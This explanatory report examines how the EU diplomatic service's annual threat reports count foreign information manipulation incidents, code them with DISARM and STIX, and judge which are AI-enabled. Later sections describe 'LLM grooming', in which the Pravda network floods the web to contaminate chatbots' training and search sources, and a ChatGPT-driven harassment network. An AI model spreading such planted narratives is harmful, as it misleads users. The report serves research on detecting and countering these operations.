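# How the EEAS FIMI threat reports count AI-enabled incidents and attribute them to states

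## What are the EEAS threat reports, and what did the fourth one find?

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, publishes an annual threat report that describes and counts attempts by foreign governments and their helpers to manipulate public debate. It calls such attempts foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The EEAS has published four reports since February 2023. The fourth came out in March 2026 and covers 2025.

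The EEAS has carried out the EU's common foreign and security policy since 2011. Its work on information manipulation began in 2015, when member states first called on it to address Russian disinformation campaigns in the context of Russia's aggression against Ukraine, according to its web page *Information Integrity and Countering Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference (FIMI)*. The East Stratcom Task Force ("stratcom" is short for strategic communications) dates from that year. Teams for the Western Balkans and the EU's southern neighbourhood followed, according to the activity report for 2022 by the EEAS (2023). The service also runs EUvsDisinfo, a public website where it documents pro-Kremlin disinformation case by case.

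China joined the list during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first threat report, the EEAS (2023) described it as "an emerging and willing FIMI actor" and named Russia and China as its two priorities. This focus limits what the reports can contain. The EEAS's mandate excludes a European party's smear campaign against a domestic rival, and the scope of the first report also excluded covert operations by governments other than Russia and China.

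### How FIMI differs from disinformation

The EU defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that someone creates and spreads for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. If the person sharing it believes it and means no harm, it is usually called misinformation. Both terms apply only to false or misleading information.

The EEAS defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Those behind it may be states or non-state actors, including their proxies at home or abroad. The fourth edition keeps this definition almost word for word.

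FIMI does not have to involve false statements. The EEAS gives the example of a network of fake social media accounts that repeats an opinion until it looks more popular than it is. Every post could be accurate, and the network would still be FIMI if a foreign actor ran it, because it deceives people about who is speaking. FIMI is broader than disinformation in this respect, but narrower in that it excludes disinformation from domestic sources. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research organisation that studies disinformation in Europe, similarly says that some disinformation is not FIMI and that FIMI includes more than disinformation.

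The phrase "non-illegal" goes back to a terminology paper that the EEAS (2021) wrote for the European Parliament. Terrorist content and hate speech have legal definitions, but the paper argued that foreign manipulators deliberately keep to conduct that is deceptive without being a crime. At the time, platforms, governments and civil society groups each had a different name for the problem, and the EEAS wanted a shared one.

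Defining FIMI by behaviour is attractive to a diplomatic service, which no longer has to rule on the truth of every claim. But it requires analysts to judge intent, coordination and foreign origin instead. A fact-checker can compare an article with the public record, whereas these are much harder to observe, and an analyst who works from public posts and websites often has to infer them.

### The vocabulary, in one invented case

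The reports take much of their terminology from cyber-threat intelligence, the practice of tracking hackers and their methods. The invented case that follows shows how the terms relate to each other.

Suppose the government of Norland wants to stop its neighbour, Selmark, from leasing a port to an EU company. It pays a marketing firm to help. The firm builds a website that copies the look of a real Selmark newspaper, the *Harbour Post*, and publishes one article there accusing the transport minister of taking a bribe. The firm also uses an AI voice-cloning tool to make an audio clip in which the minister seems to confess, and a Telegram channel posts it. Twenty fake accounts on X then each post two links to the article.

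The **threat actor** is the government, organisation, group or individual responsible for the malicious activity. Norland's government qualifies, and the marketing firm arguably does too.

A **channel** is anything that publishes or amplifies the content, such as a website, a page, a group or an account. There are 22 of them here: the false newspaper site, the Telegram channel and the twenty X accounts.

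An **observable** is a single piece of content that analysts record as a link or a file. The article, the audio clip and the forty posts on X make 42 observables.

**TTPs**, or tactics, techniques and procedures, are the patterns of behaviour. A tactic is an operational goal, such as making the bribery story look credible. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and the firm used at least two, a counterfeit newspaper and a cloned voice. The procedure is the particular combination of techniques across the whole operation. Analysts are especially interested in combinations because actors tend to reuse ones that work.

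An **incident** is an action by one or more threat actors, with specific objectives and an intent to deceive, made up of observables and TTPs. Norland's 42 observables and 22 channels count as one incident once an analyst has selected the case and encoded it in a standard format. Most of the reports' percentages are shares of incidents.

A **campaign** is a set of related incidents with a common objective. If the same firm forges a letter from the port authority two weeks later, and stages a video of angry dockers the week after that, the three incidents against Selmark count as one campaign.

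The cloned voice would make the port affair an AI-enabled incident, a short name for what the EEAS describes as an incident involving AI-related TTPs. If the analysts could see the 22 channels but could not link them to Norland, they would record the incident as unattributed.

### Four editions with four purposes

Each edition has a theme, and the yearly data make up only part of each report. When it announced the latest edition, *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards* (2026), the EEAS described the series as answering in turn how to analyse FIMI, how to counter it, how to expose and attribute it, and how to deter it.

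The first report, of February 2023, set out a standard method for investigating incidents from open sources and tested it on a pilot sample of 100 incidents from the last three months of 2022. The second, which the EEAS (2024) published in January 2024, drew on 750 incidents from December 2022 to November 2023. It proposed a framework for choosing and coordinating responses, with elections as the worked example. The third, of March 2025, introduced the FIMI Exposure Matrix, which sorts channels by their connection to a state. The fourth added a "Deterrence Playbook", a plan for using sanctions, police work, digital regulation and public resilience to deter those who order manipulation.

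The incident totals, such as 100 in a pilot sample and 750 in a full year, depend on how much the EEAS examined as well as how much manipulation there was. The fall from 750 in the second edition to 540 in the fourth is therefore not evidence that foreign manipulation declined.

### The figures for 2025

In the fourth report, the EEAS (2026) gives these headline figures for 1 January to 31 December 2025:

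| What the EEAS counted | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Incidents | 540 |
| Observables | about 43,000, on 19 platforms |
| Channels | 10,500 |
| AI-enabled incidents | 147, or 27% (41 in 2024) |
| Incidents attributed to Russia | 29% |
| Incidents attributed to China | 6% |
| Unattributed incidents | 65% |

The incidents average about 80 observables each, so the invented port incident would be one of the smaller ones. The EEAS puts the growth in AI use at about 259%. For the unattributed 65% of incidents, it reports signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure, but no link strong enough to attribute them to either state.

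Ukraine was the most frequent target, with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107, Moldova with 94 and Germany with 71. These numbers overlap because one incident can have several targets. The counts for the fifteen most-targeted countries alone add up to 599, more than the total number of incidents. Nearly half of the incidents followed a particular event, often an election or breaking news. According to the EEAS, Russia targeted votes in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire.

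In January 2024, the EEAS called the use of AI in FIMI "minimal but attention-grabbing" and considered it an evolution rather than a revolution. Two years later, it described AI-generated text, audio and video as routine tools.

These figures measure activity rather than persuasion. The EEAS found that most of the persistent operations it tracks failed to attract meaningful engagement from real users. The exception it names is Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned operation that spreads fabricated stories through false news sites and paid influencers. Its content reached between 5,000 and 4 million views on average.

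The EEAS also cautions that the incidents are a "selective, time-bound sample", and it does not claim that the findings are exhaustive or representative of FIMI as a whole. In the introduction, it calls the report the most comprehensive mapping of FIMI activities in 2025. Both statements can be true, since the largest available collection may still be unrepresentative, but people who cite the numbers are likely to repeat only the claim that the report is comprehensive.

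### Who uses the reports, and for what

The detailed records behind the totals matter most to other officials. The EEAS works with analysts in the member states through a network called the Rapid Alert System. The EEAS (2026) also describes a new internal hub meant to turn analysis into early warnings in its account of its 2025 activities, published in June 2026. The EEAS monitored manipulation with Poland, Romania and the Netherlands before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. It also contributed to the annual threat survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

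Sanctions are the most concrete use. The EEAS wrote in 2023 that its analysis had informed many of the EU's measures up to then, including sanctions. By the time of the fourth edition, the EEAS counted about 150 people and entities that the EU had listed for FIMI activities under its sanctions regime for Ukraine's territorial integrity, more than 50 under a newer regime for Russia's destabilising activities, and 12 people under the one for Belarus. One of the listed entities is the Social Design Agency, which runs Doppelgänger, an operation that imitates the websites of established news outlets. A listing can freeze assets and bar people from travelling to the EU. It requires a unanimous decision by the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the target must be identified by name. In the port affair, the Council could act against the marketing firm only after somebody had identified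 it. A well-documented incident may help identify a target, which a yearly percentage cannot do.

Platform regulation targets the accounts themselves, so X could remove the twenty fake profiles under its own terms of service without knowing who paid for them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission and national regulators can fine a large platform that neglects the risks such accounts pose. The fourth edition includes examples of enforcement, such as TikTok's action against more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts around the Moldovan election. The EEAS uses these examples to illustrate platform regulation, and they are not evidence that its own data prompted the takedowns.

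The EEAS also warns the public through EUvsDisinfo, which published articles on Russian tactics ahead of the Moldovan vote. The EEAS puts the site's 2025 audience at over 40 million users. The site's database held more than 19,500 cases by the end of that year, but it is separate from the collection of 540 incidents, so adding or comparing the two would make no sense. For the fourth edition, the EEAS also opened the FIMI Explorer, an interactive public dashboard that shows which channels are connected.

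The EEAS also uses its annual totals to argue for policy. In its introduction to the fourth edition, it notes that one in four incidents involved AI tools, then argues that the EU must scale up its response. It closes by calling for "sustained and proportionate investment" in countering FIMI. The service that measures the threat is therefore also asking for the means to fight it. Security agencies are often in this position, and it does not make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to find out how the EEAS arrives at them.

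## How does online activity become one counted incident?

Each of the 540 incidents in the fourth report has a record that an analyst decided to create. The EEAS described the procedure, which it calls the Analysis Cycle, in its first report. Analysts monitor known channels, choose cases worth investigating, collect and code the evidence, share the results, and adjust the monitoring based on what they found. The EEAS used the same procedure for the 750 incidents in the second report. In the fourth, it refers only briefly to "a proven methodology", so the first report is still the main source on how incidents are counted.

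### Choosing what to watch

Monitoring starts from a list of channels the analysts already know. According to the EEAS, a channel can be on the list because a government openly runs it, as with an embassy's social media account, or because researchers have attributed it to a covert operation. Analysts follow what these channels publish and which other outlets repeat it. If an obscure website keeps amplifying the same material, analysts may add it to the list.

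This is a sensible use of limited time, because manipulators reuse their channels. In the second report, the EEAS found that most channels appeared in only one or two cases, but that some, particularly on Telegram, appeared in dozens (the maximum was 84). But an operation that has no contact with any listed channel is hard to find. In the invented port affair, analysts would probably see the cloned-voice clip the same day if the Telegram channel that posts it had already spread Norland's material during an election. They might never see it if Norland's marketing firm used only new accounts.

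The list also reflects the EEAS's focus on Russia and China, as well as the regions where it has staff. In its account of its 2025 activities, the EEAS says its Sub-Saharan Africa Task Force expanded its monitoring to sixteen countries and regions that year, and that other teams cover the Western Balkans, the Middle East and North Africa. The East Stratcom Task Force set up monitoring in Armenia ahead of the June 2026 parliamentary election.

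The choice of what to monitor affects how many incidents are counted. In the fourth report, the EEAS counts 18 incidents against Armenia in 2025 and describes the country as increasingly targeted. An increase is plausible given the approaching election, but closer monitoring would also have raised the count, and readers can't distinguish the two effects from the total alone.

### From a suspicious post to a case

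The listed channels publish far more than anyone could investigate, so the next phase is triage. The EEAS keeps activity that fits the definition of FIMI, looks potentially harmful, bears directly on EU policy and falls within its mandate. By the second report, it was also searching specifically for techniques it considered high-risk. Neither report gives the number of candidates the analysts set aside.

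The first report's pilot study also limited its count to incidents in which channels already attributed to Russia or China played a significant role in starting, relaying or amplifying the content. This condition probably no longer applies in the same form, since the EEAS left 65% of the 2025 incidents unattributed. If the criteria have loosened, some incidents in the fourth report would not have qualified for the first.

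Once a case passes triage, analysts try to establish where the content first appeared and how it spread. They work from open sources, and they archive what they find because threat actors often delete their traces.

In the second report, the EEAS gives a simplified example of the path that analysts have to reconstruct. Someone uploads a forged document to a new and unknown website. Fake accounts on several platforms link to it, well-known aggregator accounts share those posts, and more established sites finally report on the "discussion". Analysts have to decide how far along this path to keep collecting. The largest incident in the pilot had 51 observables, not counting retweets and similar reposts. If the forty X posts in the port affair had been retweeted a total of 300 times, the incident would have 42 observables without the retweets and 342 with them.

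### Coding the behaviour with DISARM

The analysts then describe what the people behind the incident did, using codes from DISARM, a public catalogue of manipulation techniques. A working group of the Credibility Coalition created it by extracting common techniques from published investigations, and the DISARM Foundation now maintains it. It divides an operation into four phases: planning, preparation, execution and assessment. Each phase contains tactics, which in turn contain techniques. The catalogue had more than a hundred techniques when the EEAS described it in 2023.

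In the port affair, hacking the real *Harbour Post*'s account would have served the same tactic as copying its website, but it is a different technique with its own code. Cloning the voice is a technique for producing content, and using the twenty X accounts is a technique for amplifying it. Together, the codes form a behavioural profile that analysts can compare with those of other incidents.

Across the 100 pilot incidents, analysts recorded 308 uses of 72 different techniques, or about three per incident. Of these, 67% belonged to the preparation phase, 20% to execution and 13% to planning. These proportions partly reflect what outsiders can see, since they can inspect a fake video but not the meeting where someone commissioned it. The recorded techniques are best read as a minimum, because an incident may well involve others that left no public trace.

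Coding also takes judgement, because two careful people could disagree about whether a misleading article distorts real facts or fabricates new ones. The EEAS acknowledged in the first report that DISARM still needed more precise definitions and more reliable measurement. It did not publish a test of how often two analysts choose the same codes for the same incident. This matters most for statistics that depend on a few specific codes, such as the count of AI-enabled incidents.

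### Storing the record in STIX

The finished analysis goes into a database in a format called STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression. Cybersecurity specialists developed it to exchange information about attacks, and the non-profit standards body OASIS Open manages it. STIX breaks a case down into objects and the relationships between them. The EEAS uses several standard objects and has added its own for channels, events, languages and narratives. The port affair would look roughly like this:

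| STIX object | Entry for the port affair |
|---|---|
| Incident | Bribery story about the transport minister, with start date and presumed objective |
| Observable | The article, the audio clip and the forty X posts |
| Channel | The false newspaper site, the Telegram channel and the twenty X accounts |
| Identity | The minister and Selmark, as targets |
| Threat actor | Norland's government, if the analysts can establish its role |
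| Event | The planned signing of the port lease |
| Vulnerability | Existing public distrust of port contracts |
| Language | Selmarkian |
| Attack pattern | The DISARM techniques, such as copying a newspaper |
| Course of action | The real *Harbour Post*'s denial |
| Narrative | "Selmark's ministers are for sale" |

Relationships link these entries and read almost like ordinary sentences, such as "Norland's government *targets* Selmark" or "a channel *publishes* an observable." An analyst can leave entries blank and fill them in later, and a colleague elsewhere can add a single channel or narrative without redoing the whole case.

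The format is useful mainly because others use it too. According to the EEAS, the EU and the United States agreed on a shared standard for exchanging FIMI data in 2023. Meta and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also released research findings in structured form that year. The EEAS states in its fourth report that it encoded every incident in STIX.

The yearly total is in effect the number of incident objects in this database. STIX standardises how analysts record an incident but not how much activity belongs in one, so two teams could encode the same posts in valid files and arrive at different totals.

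### Where one incident ends and the next begins

The official definition does not settle this either. An incident has specific objectives and a campaign has a common one, so almost any sequence of posts can fit either description, depending on how narrowly an analyst reads "objective". The first two reports, which set out the method, contain no rule on the following points:

- how much time must pass before new posts make a new incident
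- whether a translation, a new platform or a new target starts one
- whether a second fabrication with the same message starts one
- how many observables or channels an incident needs
- whether analysts merge two records if they later find that the same people were behind both

In the pilot data, the median incident lasted 37 hours, from the first observable to the last relevant push to amplify it, so the analysts seem to have treated a short burst of activity as one incident. Some of the incidents they recorded as new were continuations of older ones, or recycled old content. After the explosion on the Kerch Strait bridge in October 2022, Russian channels accused NATO and British intelligence of involvement. The EEAS describes "a series of incidents" that grew into a campaign over the following weeks, so one continuing accusation produced several incidents.

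In other cases, the analysts grouped more activity into one incident. Five pilot incidents involved both China and Russia. Chinese diplomatic accounts and state-controlled outlets published cartoons or collages, and Russian channels later reused them, sometimes in translation. The analysts counted each case as a single incident, even though a second government had joined in and the material had reached a new audience. They may have had a good reason for treating these cases differently from the bridge story, but outsiders can't check that reason or apply it to other data without seeing the rule.

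A longer version of the port affair shows how much depends on this. Norland's firm begins with the bribery story, which has 42 observables. Two weeks later, the false *Harbour Post* publishes a forged letter from the port authority, and each of the twenty X accounts links to it once, adding 21 observables. A week after that, the Telegram channel posts a staged video of angry dockers, and sixteen of the X accounts share it, adding 17 more. The total is 80 observables from the same 22 channels.

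The earlier account counted the three episodes as three incidents in one campaign. An analyst could defend that count because the three fabrications were separate, were published weeks apart and used different techniques. Another analyst could record one incident with three stages, because the same channels were used throughout for the same objective, stopping the lease.

| | Recorded as one incident | Recorded as three incidents |
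|---|---|---|
| Observables | 80 | 80 |
| Channels | 22 | 22 |
| Observables per incident | 80 | about 27 |
| Incidents targeting Selmark | 1 | 3 |
| AI-enabled incidents | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Norland's conduct is the same in both columns, but the AI share changes because the cloned voice appears only in the bribery story. The attributed share would change in the same way if the analysts could link only the forged letter to Norland.

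If the EEAS always divides activity into incidents in the same way, shares within a single year are still meaningful, and a small team with internal guidance may well be fairly consistent. Comparisons between years are less reliable because staff, tools and habits have changed. Comparisons with another organisation that divides activity differently are less reliable still.

### The four editions compared

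Russian channels took part in 88 of the 100 pilot incidents and Chinese channels in 17. The third report counts 505 incidents for 2024. EEAS's *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* (2025), a web summary of that report, gives "over 500" incidents, at least 38,000 accounts and at least 25 platforms.

| Edition | Period covered | Incidents | Channels | Observables | Platforms |
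|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2023) | 1 Oct to 5 Dec 2022 | 100 | 616 | 993 | no total given |
| Second (2024) | 1 Dec 2022 to 30 Nov 2023 | 750 | about 4,000 | no total given | no total given |
| Third (2025) | 2024 | 505 | 38,000 | 68,000 | 25 |
| Fourth (2026) | 1 Jan to 31 Dec 2025 | 540 | 10,500 | 43,000 | 19 |

Between the third and fourth editions, the number of incidents rose by 7%, while the number of channels fell by 72% and the number of observables by 37%. An average incident had about 135 observables in the 2024 data and about 80 in the 2025 data. Between the second and third editions, the number of incidents fell by a third while the number of channels grew more than ninefold. The incident count moved in the opposite direction to the channel count both times, so it is unlikely to be even a rough measure of the volume of manipulation.

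The incident count does not measure volume because every incident counts once, whatever its size. The average number of observables per incident doesn't show how much incidents vary in size either. For example, a year with 500 small incidents of 20 observables each and 40 large ones of 825 each would have 540 incidents and 43,000 observables, the same totals as in 2025, and an average of about 80. But no incident would be near that average, and 7% of the incidents would account for 77% of the observables. The real distribution may be quite different, but the totals alone cannot rule this one out.

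Dividing channels by incidents is even less informative, because one channel can take part in many incidents. The second edition's figures give about five different channels per incident, but the EEAS also reports that these channels were active 9,800 times, or about 13 appearances per incident.

In the fourth report, the EEAS writes that attacks "increased in frequency and intensity". The 7% rise in incidents is weak evidence of greater frequency, since a modest change in monitoring or in how analysts divide cases could produce it. If intensity means the amount of material per incident, it fell by about 40%. The EEAS may mean something else, such as the sophistication of the operations or their combination with sabotage and drone incursions, but the totals do not measure either.

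The drop in channels and observables could have several causes. Operators may have used fewer throwaway accounts, or platforms may have removed more of them before analysts could save the posts. The EEAS may also have collected less from each network or changed how it identifies duplicates. There were about four observables per recorded channel in 2025, compared with fewer than two in 2024, which would fit either fewer throwaway accounts or a change in collection.

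When the EEAS presented the second edition's 750 incidents, it said this was almost double the previous year's number and attributed the growth largely to its new method, which allowed more targeted detection. The pilot recorded 100 incidents in 66 days, or about 1.5 a day, and the 2025 figure works out at about the same rate. Similar rates are roughly what one would expect if analysts' time limited the count, although the pilot's round number suggests that the EEAS simply stopped at 100.

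Changes in what analysts record can also look like changes in manipulators' behaviour. In 2023, the EEAS began systematically recording whether incidents were linked to particular events, and found such a link in 21% of that year's incidents. In 2025, the share was nearly half. Manipulators may now pay more attention to elections and breaking news, but analysts may also have become more thorough in recording these links.

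### What the sample misses

The EEAS is open about most of these limits. In the second report, it warned readers not to draw conclusions about general trends from its data, which served "illustrative purposes". The fourth report's disclaimer describes the data as selective, and a footnote adds that the EEAS "does not cover all regions or languages" and that the real scope of FIMI operations could extend far beyond what the report shows.

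Gaps in language coverage are probably the hardest to estimate from outside. The pilot's observables were in 30 languages, but 38% were in Russian and 36% in English. If a network works in a language that nobody on the team follows, the team records nothing, just as it would if the network didn't exist. The number of countries that the EEAS saw under attack rose from 53 in the second report to 90 in the third and more than 100 in the fourth. Either wider targeting or wider monitoring could explain the increase. In the second report, the EEAS noted that other organisations had found activity in Australia and Latin America beyond what it had observed directly.

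In the 2025 data, 88% of the observables come from X and 7% from the next platform. The EEAS gives three reasons: networks of fake accounts operate on X, such accounts are easy to create there, and data from X are easier to obtain. Most other large platforms restrict researchers' access. The EEAS does not estimate how much of X's share is due to manipulation on the platform and how much is due to easier access to data.

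The totals depend heavily on X. Without it, about 5,200 observables remain for the other 18 platforms, or just under ten per incident. That is close to the average in the pilot, which did include Twitter, as X was then called. In the second edition, Telegram was the most used platform, slightly ahead of X with 496 uses against 452. Those figures count uses of a platform, not pieces of content, so they are not directly comparable with the 88%, and the difference is not enough to conclude that Russian operators had moved from Telegram to X. The EEAS notes that many incidents aimed at Ukraine and Eastern Europe appear on Telegram, and that Facebook pages and groups are common in incidents aimed at African countries.

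The abundance of data from X distorts the incident total less than it distorts the number of observables, because a Telegram operation with ten saved messages and an X operation with a thousand each count as one incident. Analysts still have to notice the Telegram operation before they can count it.

### The dispute over states that the EEAS does not watch

The most contested limit is the focus on Russia and China. In *The EU's FIMI Turn*, Proto, Lamoso‐González and Bouza García (2025) point out that the EEAS presents FIMI as a comprehensive framework for information threats but applies it to two states it already presumes have bad intent. They call this reasoning circular because, if Russia always intends to manipulate, anything from a Russian source is FIMI regardless of its content. The concept then risks becoming another name for whatever Russia and China say. They ask whether the framework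 could deal with attempts by the United States or Israel to influence European opinion, and whether the EU would treat Elon Musk's support for the far-right AfD before Germany's 2025 election as FIMI.

Proto and colleagues argue that by describing the problem as foreign and hostile, the EEAS made it more manageable and brought it into line with its own mandate. They do not dispute that FIMI exists or that Russia uses information as a weapon.

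The written definition requires behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, so a statement does not qualify merely because it is Russian, and the charge of circularity goes too far. The critics have a better case when it comes to the pilot data. The joint Chinese and Russian incidents included cartoons, some of which accused the United States or questioned whether sanctions on Russia worked. Chinese diplomats and state media published them under their own names, so it is hard to see who was deceived about the source. Some may have contained false claims, but questioning sanctions is an ordinary political opinion.

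Musk's support for the AfD raises the same difficulty. It would be hard to call the endorsement itself deceptive because he gave it openly. It would be easier to call it deceptive if a platform secretly adjusted its algorithm to favour a party. But if openness is a defence for Musk, it should also carry some weight when a Chinese embassy posts a cartoon.

Activists have made the accusation more strongly. *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report* (2026), published on the Compossible blog on the same day as the fourth report and produced partly with AI tools, calls the omission of American and Israeli operations a political choice. It assigns DISARM codes to activities including a speech in Poland in which Kristi Noem, then the US homeland security secretary, supported a presidential candidate. It also claims that American and Israeli actors are behind a significant part of the EEAS's unattributed 65%.

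Supporting that last claim would require matching particular operations to particular records, and the EEAS describes its unattributed incidents as showing signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure. The coding exercise in *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report* is more instructive, though perhaps not in the way intended. A cabinet member's campaign speech may be improper interference, but it is public and its speaker is known. Since someone can still find DISARM codes for it, the codes describe methods of communication and cannot by themselves establish deception, including when the EEAS uses them.

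In the first report, the EEAS said it chose its focus based on its mandate and its priorities at the time, and described its findings as one part of a broader threat landscape. It calls the framework "actor-agnostic", meaning analysts can apply it to any state and even to domestic manipulation. The EEAS expects other organisations to cover the actors that matter to them and share their results in the same format.

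This is a reasonable defence of specialisation, since no team can watch everyone. But specialisation only works if somebody else watches the remaining states, and a framework that could apply to any government has not yet been tested on an ally. Analysts who start from known Russian and Chinese channels will also mostly find activity connected to those channels, which reinforces the gap. The United States appears in the 2025 figures as the target of 51 incidents. Its absence as a perpetrator, like Israel's, results from where the EEAS looked, and the report contains no evidence either way about what those governments did.

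## What makes an incident AI-enabled?

In the fourth report, the EEAS writes that 27% of the incidents it detected in 2025 (147 of 540) "involved AI-related TTPs". TTPs are the behaviours that analysts code in each incident's record, so the EEAS presumably counts an incident if its record contains at least one AI-related code. In the other 393 incidents, analysts saw no AI use, suspected it but could not confirm it, or did not check.

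The EEAS total of 540 incidents for 2025 covers all incidents, with or without AI. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), in *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space*, reported it as the number of incidents involving AI, three times the 180 of the year before. The 180 matches neither the 41 AI-enabled incidents that the EEAS counted for 2024 nor its overall total of 505 for that year.

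### One label for very different incidents

Each incident as a whole is labelled either AI-enabled or not. Suppose Norland's marketing firm sets up an invented news site, pays people to write every article, and uses an image generator once, to draw the logo. In another operation, it releases forty fully synthetic videos of Selmark's ministers in six languages. Each operation could add one to the count of AI-enabled incidents. The EEAS mentions AI-generated logos among its examples and includes videos ranging "from AI-assisted to fully generated content".

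The 27% is therefore a share of incidents and doesn't measure how much of the material came from AI. If each of the 147 incidents contained a single AI-made item, those items would be about 0.3% of the year's 43,000 observables. If AI produced everything in them, the share could be 27% or higher, depending on how many observables those incidents contained.

The EEAS publishes no list of the codes that count as AI-related, no minimum amount of AI use, and no breakdown by type. Readers can't tell whether the 147 incidents involved mostly cloned voices or mostly machine translations. In the introduction, the EEAS rephrases the figure as one in four incidents that "involved the use of AI tools to produce or distribute content". This makes clear that distribution counts as well as production, but it doesn't mean quite the same thing as the wording about TTPs. An operation that tries to influence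 chatbots would fit the wording about TTPs but might not fit the one about tools.

### The categories and the codes behind them

The EEAS comes closest to defining an AI-enabled incident in a diagram of AI in FIMI, which has nine entries. Three cover content creation: text, audio and video, and images. Three cover distribution: networks of fake accounts, mass production, and translation or adaptation. The EEAS presents the remaining three as challenges: "LLM grooming" (flooding the web to influence large language models, the systems behind chatbots), the use of sheer volume to push content up in social media feeds, and "cognitive chaos", its term for the erosion of trust in sources of information. Cognitive chaos is an effect on the audience that an analyst could hardly code as a technique, so the diagram works better as an overview of the subject than as a coding guide.

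DISARM, the catalogue analysts take their codes from, is more precise. The pairings below come from comparing the EEAS's examples with the definitions in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques*.

| EEAS category | Closest DISARM techniques | Possible without generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Develop AI-Generated Text (T0085.001) | No, except perhaps for simple text-producing bots |
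| Synthetic audio and video | Develop AI-Generated Audio (T0088.001), Develop AI-Generated Videos (T0087.001) | No |
| Synthetic images | Develop AI-Generated Images (T0086.002), AI-Generated Account Imagery (T0145.002) | No |
| Networks of fake accounts | Create Bot Accounts (T0090.003), Bots Amplify via Automated Forwarding and Reposting (T0049.003) | Yes, with an ordinary script |
| Mass production | Flood Information Space (T0049), Use Copypasta (T0084.001) | Yes, by copying and pasting |
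| Translation | Machine Translated Text (T0085.008) | Yes, with older translation software |
| LLM grooming | Possibly Flood Information Space (T0049) | Yes, because AI is the target |

For audio, video and images, DISARM codes the use of AI separately from older editing techniques. If Norland's firm slowed down a real recording until the transport minister sounded drunk, analysts would use a code for "cheap fakes", and the edit alone would not make the incident AI-enabled.

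Operators can run fake accounts, produce content in volume and translate it without AI. DISARM's example of a bot is a simple program that retweets every post containing a certain keyword, and the EEAS's description of mass production includes content that operators "simply copy/pasted". If the EEAS counted every incident with a network of fake accounts as AI-enabled, the share would probably be much higher than 27%, because it cites such networks as one reason X makes up 88% of the observables. Its analysts presumably look for some further sign of AI, but the report doesn't specify which.

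DISARM also has a code for the service an operator uses, separate from the code for the content it produces. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0154.002* covers "AI media platforms" such as Midjourney and DALL-E. In one of its examples, Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network of fake accounts, used the video app CapCut to create synthetic news presenters before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Two of the example's five codes refer to AI, one for the platform and one for the video. Having two AI codes doesn't affect a yes-or-no label, but it would inflate a count of AI techniques.

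The codes also change between versions. Debunk.org, a group that investigates disinformation, explains in *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* that version 1.6.1 has 391 techniques and no longer includes T0090, the general code for creating inauthentic accounts. Debunk.org had used that code in two earlier investigations. It warns that two lists of codes are fully comparable only if they use the same version.

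### When the chatbot is the target

LLM grooming is the hardest type of incident to classify as AI-enabled. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) defines it as the large-scale contamination of the data that language models learn from. Groomers publish huge amounts of material on the open web and wait for AI companies to collect it, whereas in ordinary data poisoning an attacker corrupts a dataset that a developer has curated. The material can reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or through documents the chatbot finds when it searches for an answer.

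The EEAS's example is Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that pose as news aggregators. In 2025, it published around 10,000 articles a day across 101 websites. DFRLab, in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), found that the sites appeared fully automated and published only reposts and translations. The American Sunlight Project examined 108 newer domains and subdomains, which brought the known total to 182, and concluded that the network appeared to be set up to flood language models.

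There is good evidence that the Pravda network's material reaches chatbots. DFRLab reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that popular chatbots often cited Pravda domains as sources. CheckFirst, its research partner, also described in *"Pravda" Network* how the network's links had polluted Wikipedia, which many language models draw on.

It is harder to establish whether the operators intended this. DFRLab says the operation translated Russian news to reach more people and get around sanctions, and articles translated for those purposes could end up in chatbots' answers without anyone having planned it. The EEAS writes only that Portal Kombat "is suspected of" grooming. More direct evidence of intent has come from 73 leaked files of the Social Design Agency, the sanctioned Moscow firm behind Doppelgänger. According to a report in Jewish World Review,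 the files suggest that Russian operators want to control the sources that search engines and language models rely on. But CheckFirst connects the Pravda network to a different company, TigerWeb, so the files don't establish what Portal Kombat's operators intended.

Grooming targets AI systems, so it can be AI-related even if the people doing it never use AI. They could write every article by hand and publish them for web crawlers to find. If the EEAS counts such cases, its total includes some incidents in which AI was the target rather than the tool. And if it treats everything Portal Kombat publishes as grooming, any incident the network amplifies could qualify, however conventional the original content was.

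### What counts as evidence of AI use

The best evidence of AI use usually comes from operators' carelessness. In September 2023, an X account belonging to the Russian opposition leader Alexey Navalny posted about his treatment in prison. Over a week later, an account named "Nikki" replied that it could not fulfil the request because it went against OpenAI's policy on hate speech and harassment. In *Hey, fellow humans*, ISD traced the account to a network of at least 64 that appeared to be using ChatGPT to harass Navalny and his associates. The refusal message is close to proof that Nikki used AI, but the case for the other accounts rests on their resemblance to Nikki.

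The EEAS found several traces of this kind on the Falsos Amigos ("false friends") websites, which republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as their own:

- Prompts for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, remained in the file names of several favicons, the small icons in a browser tab.
- Error messages and AI prompts appeared on the websites themselves.
- Some sites filled up with unusually large numbers of articles in a very short time.
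- The rewritten articles often appeared at almost the same time as the CGTN originals.

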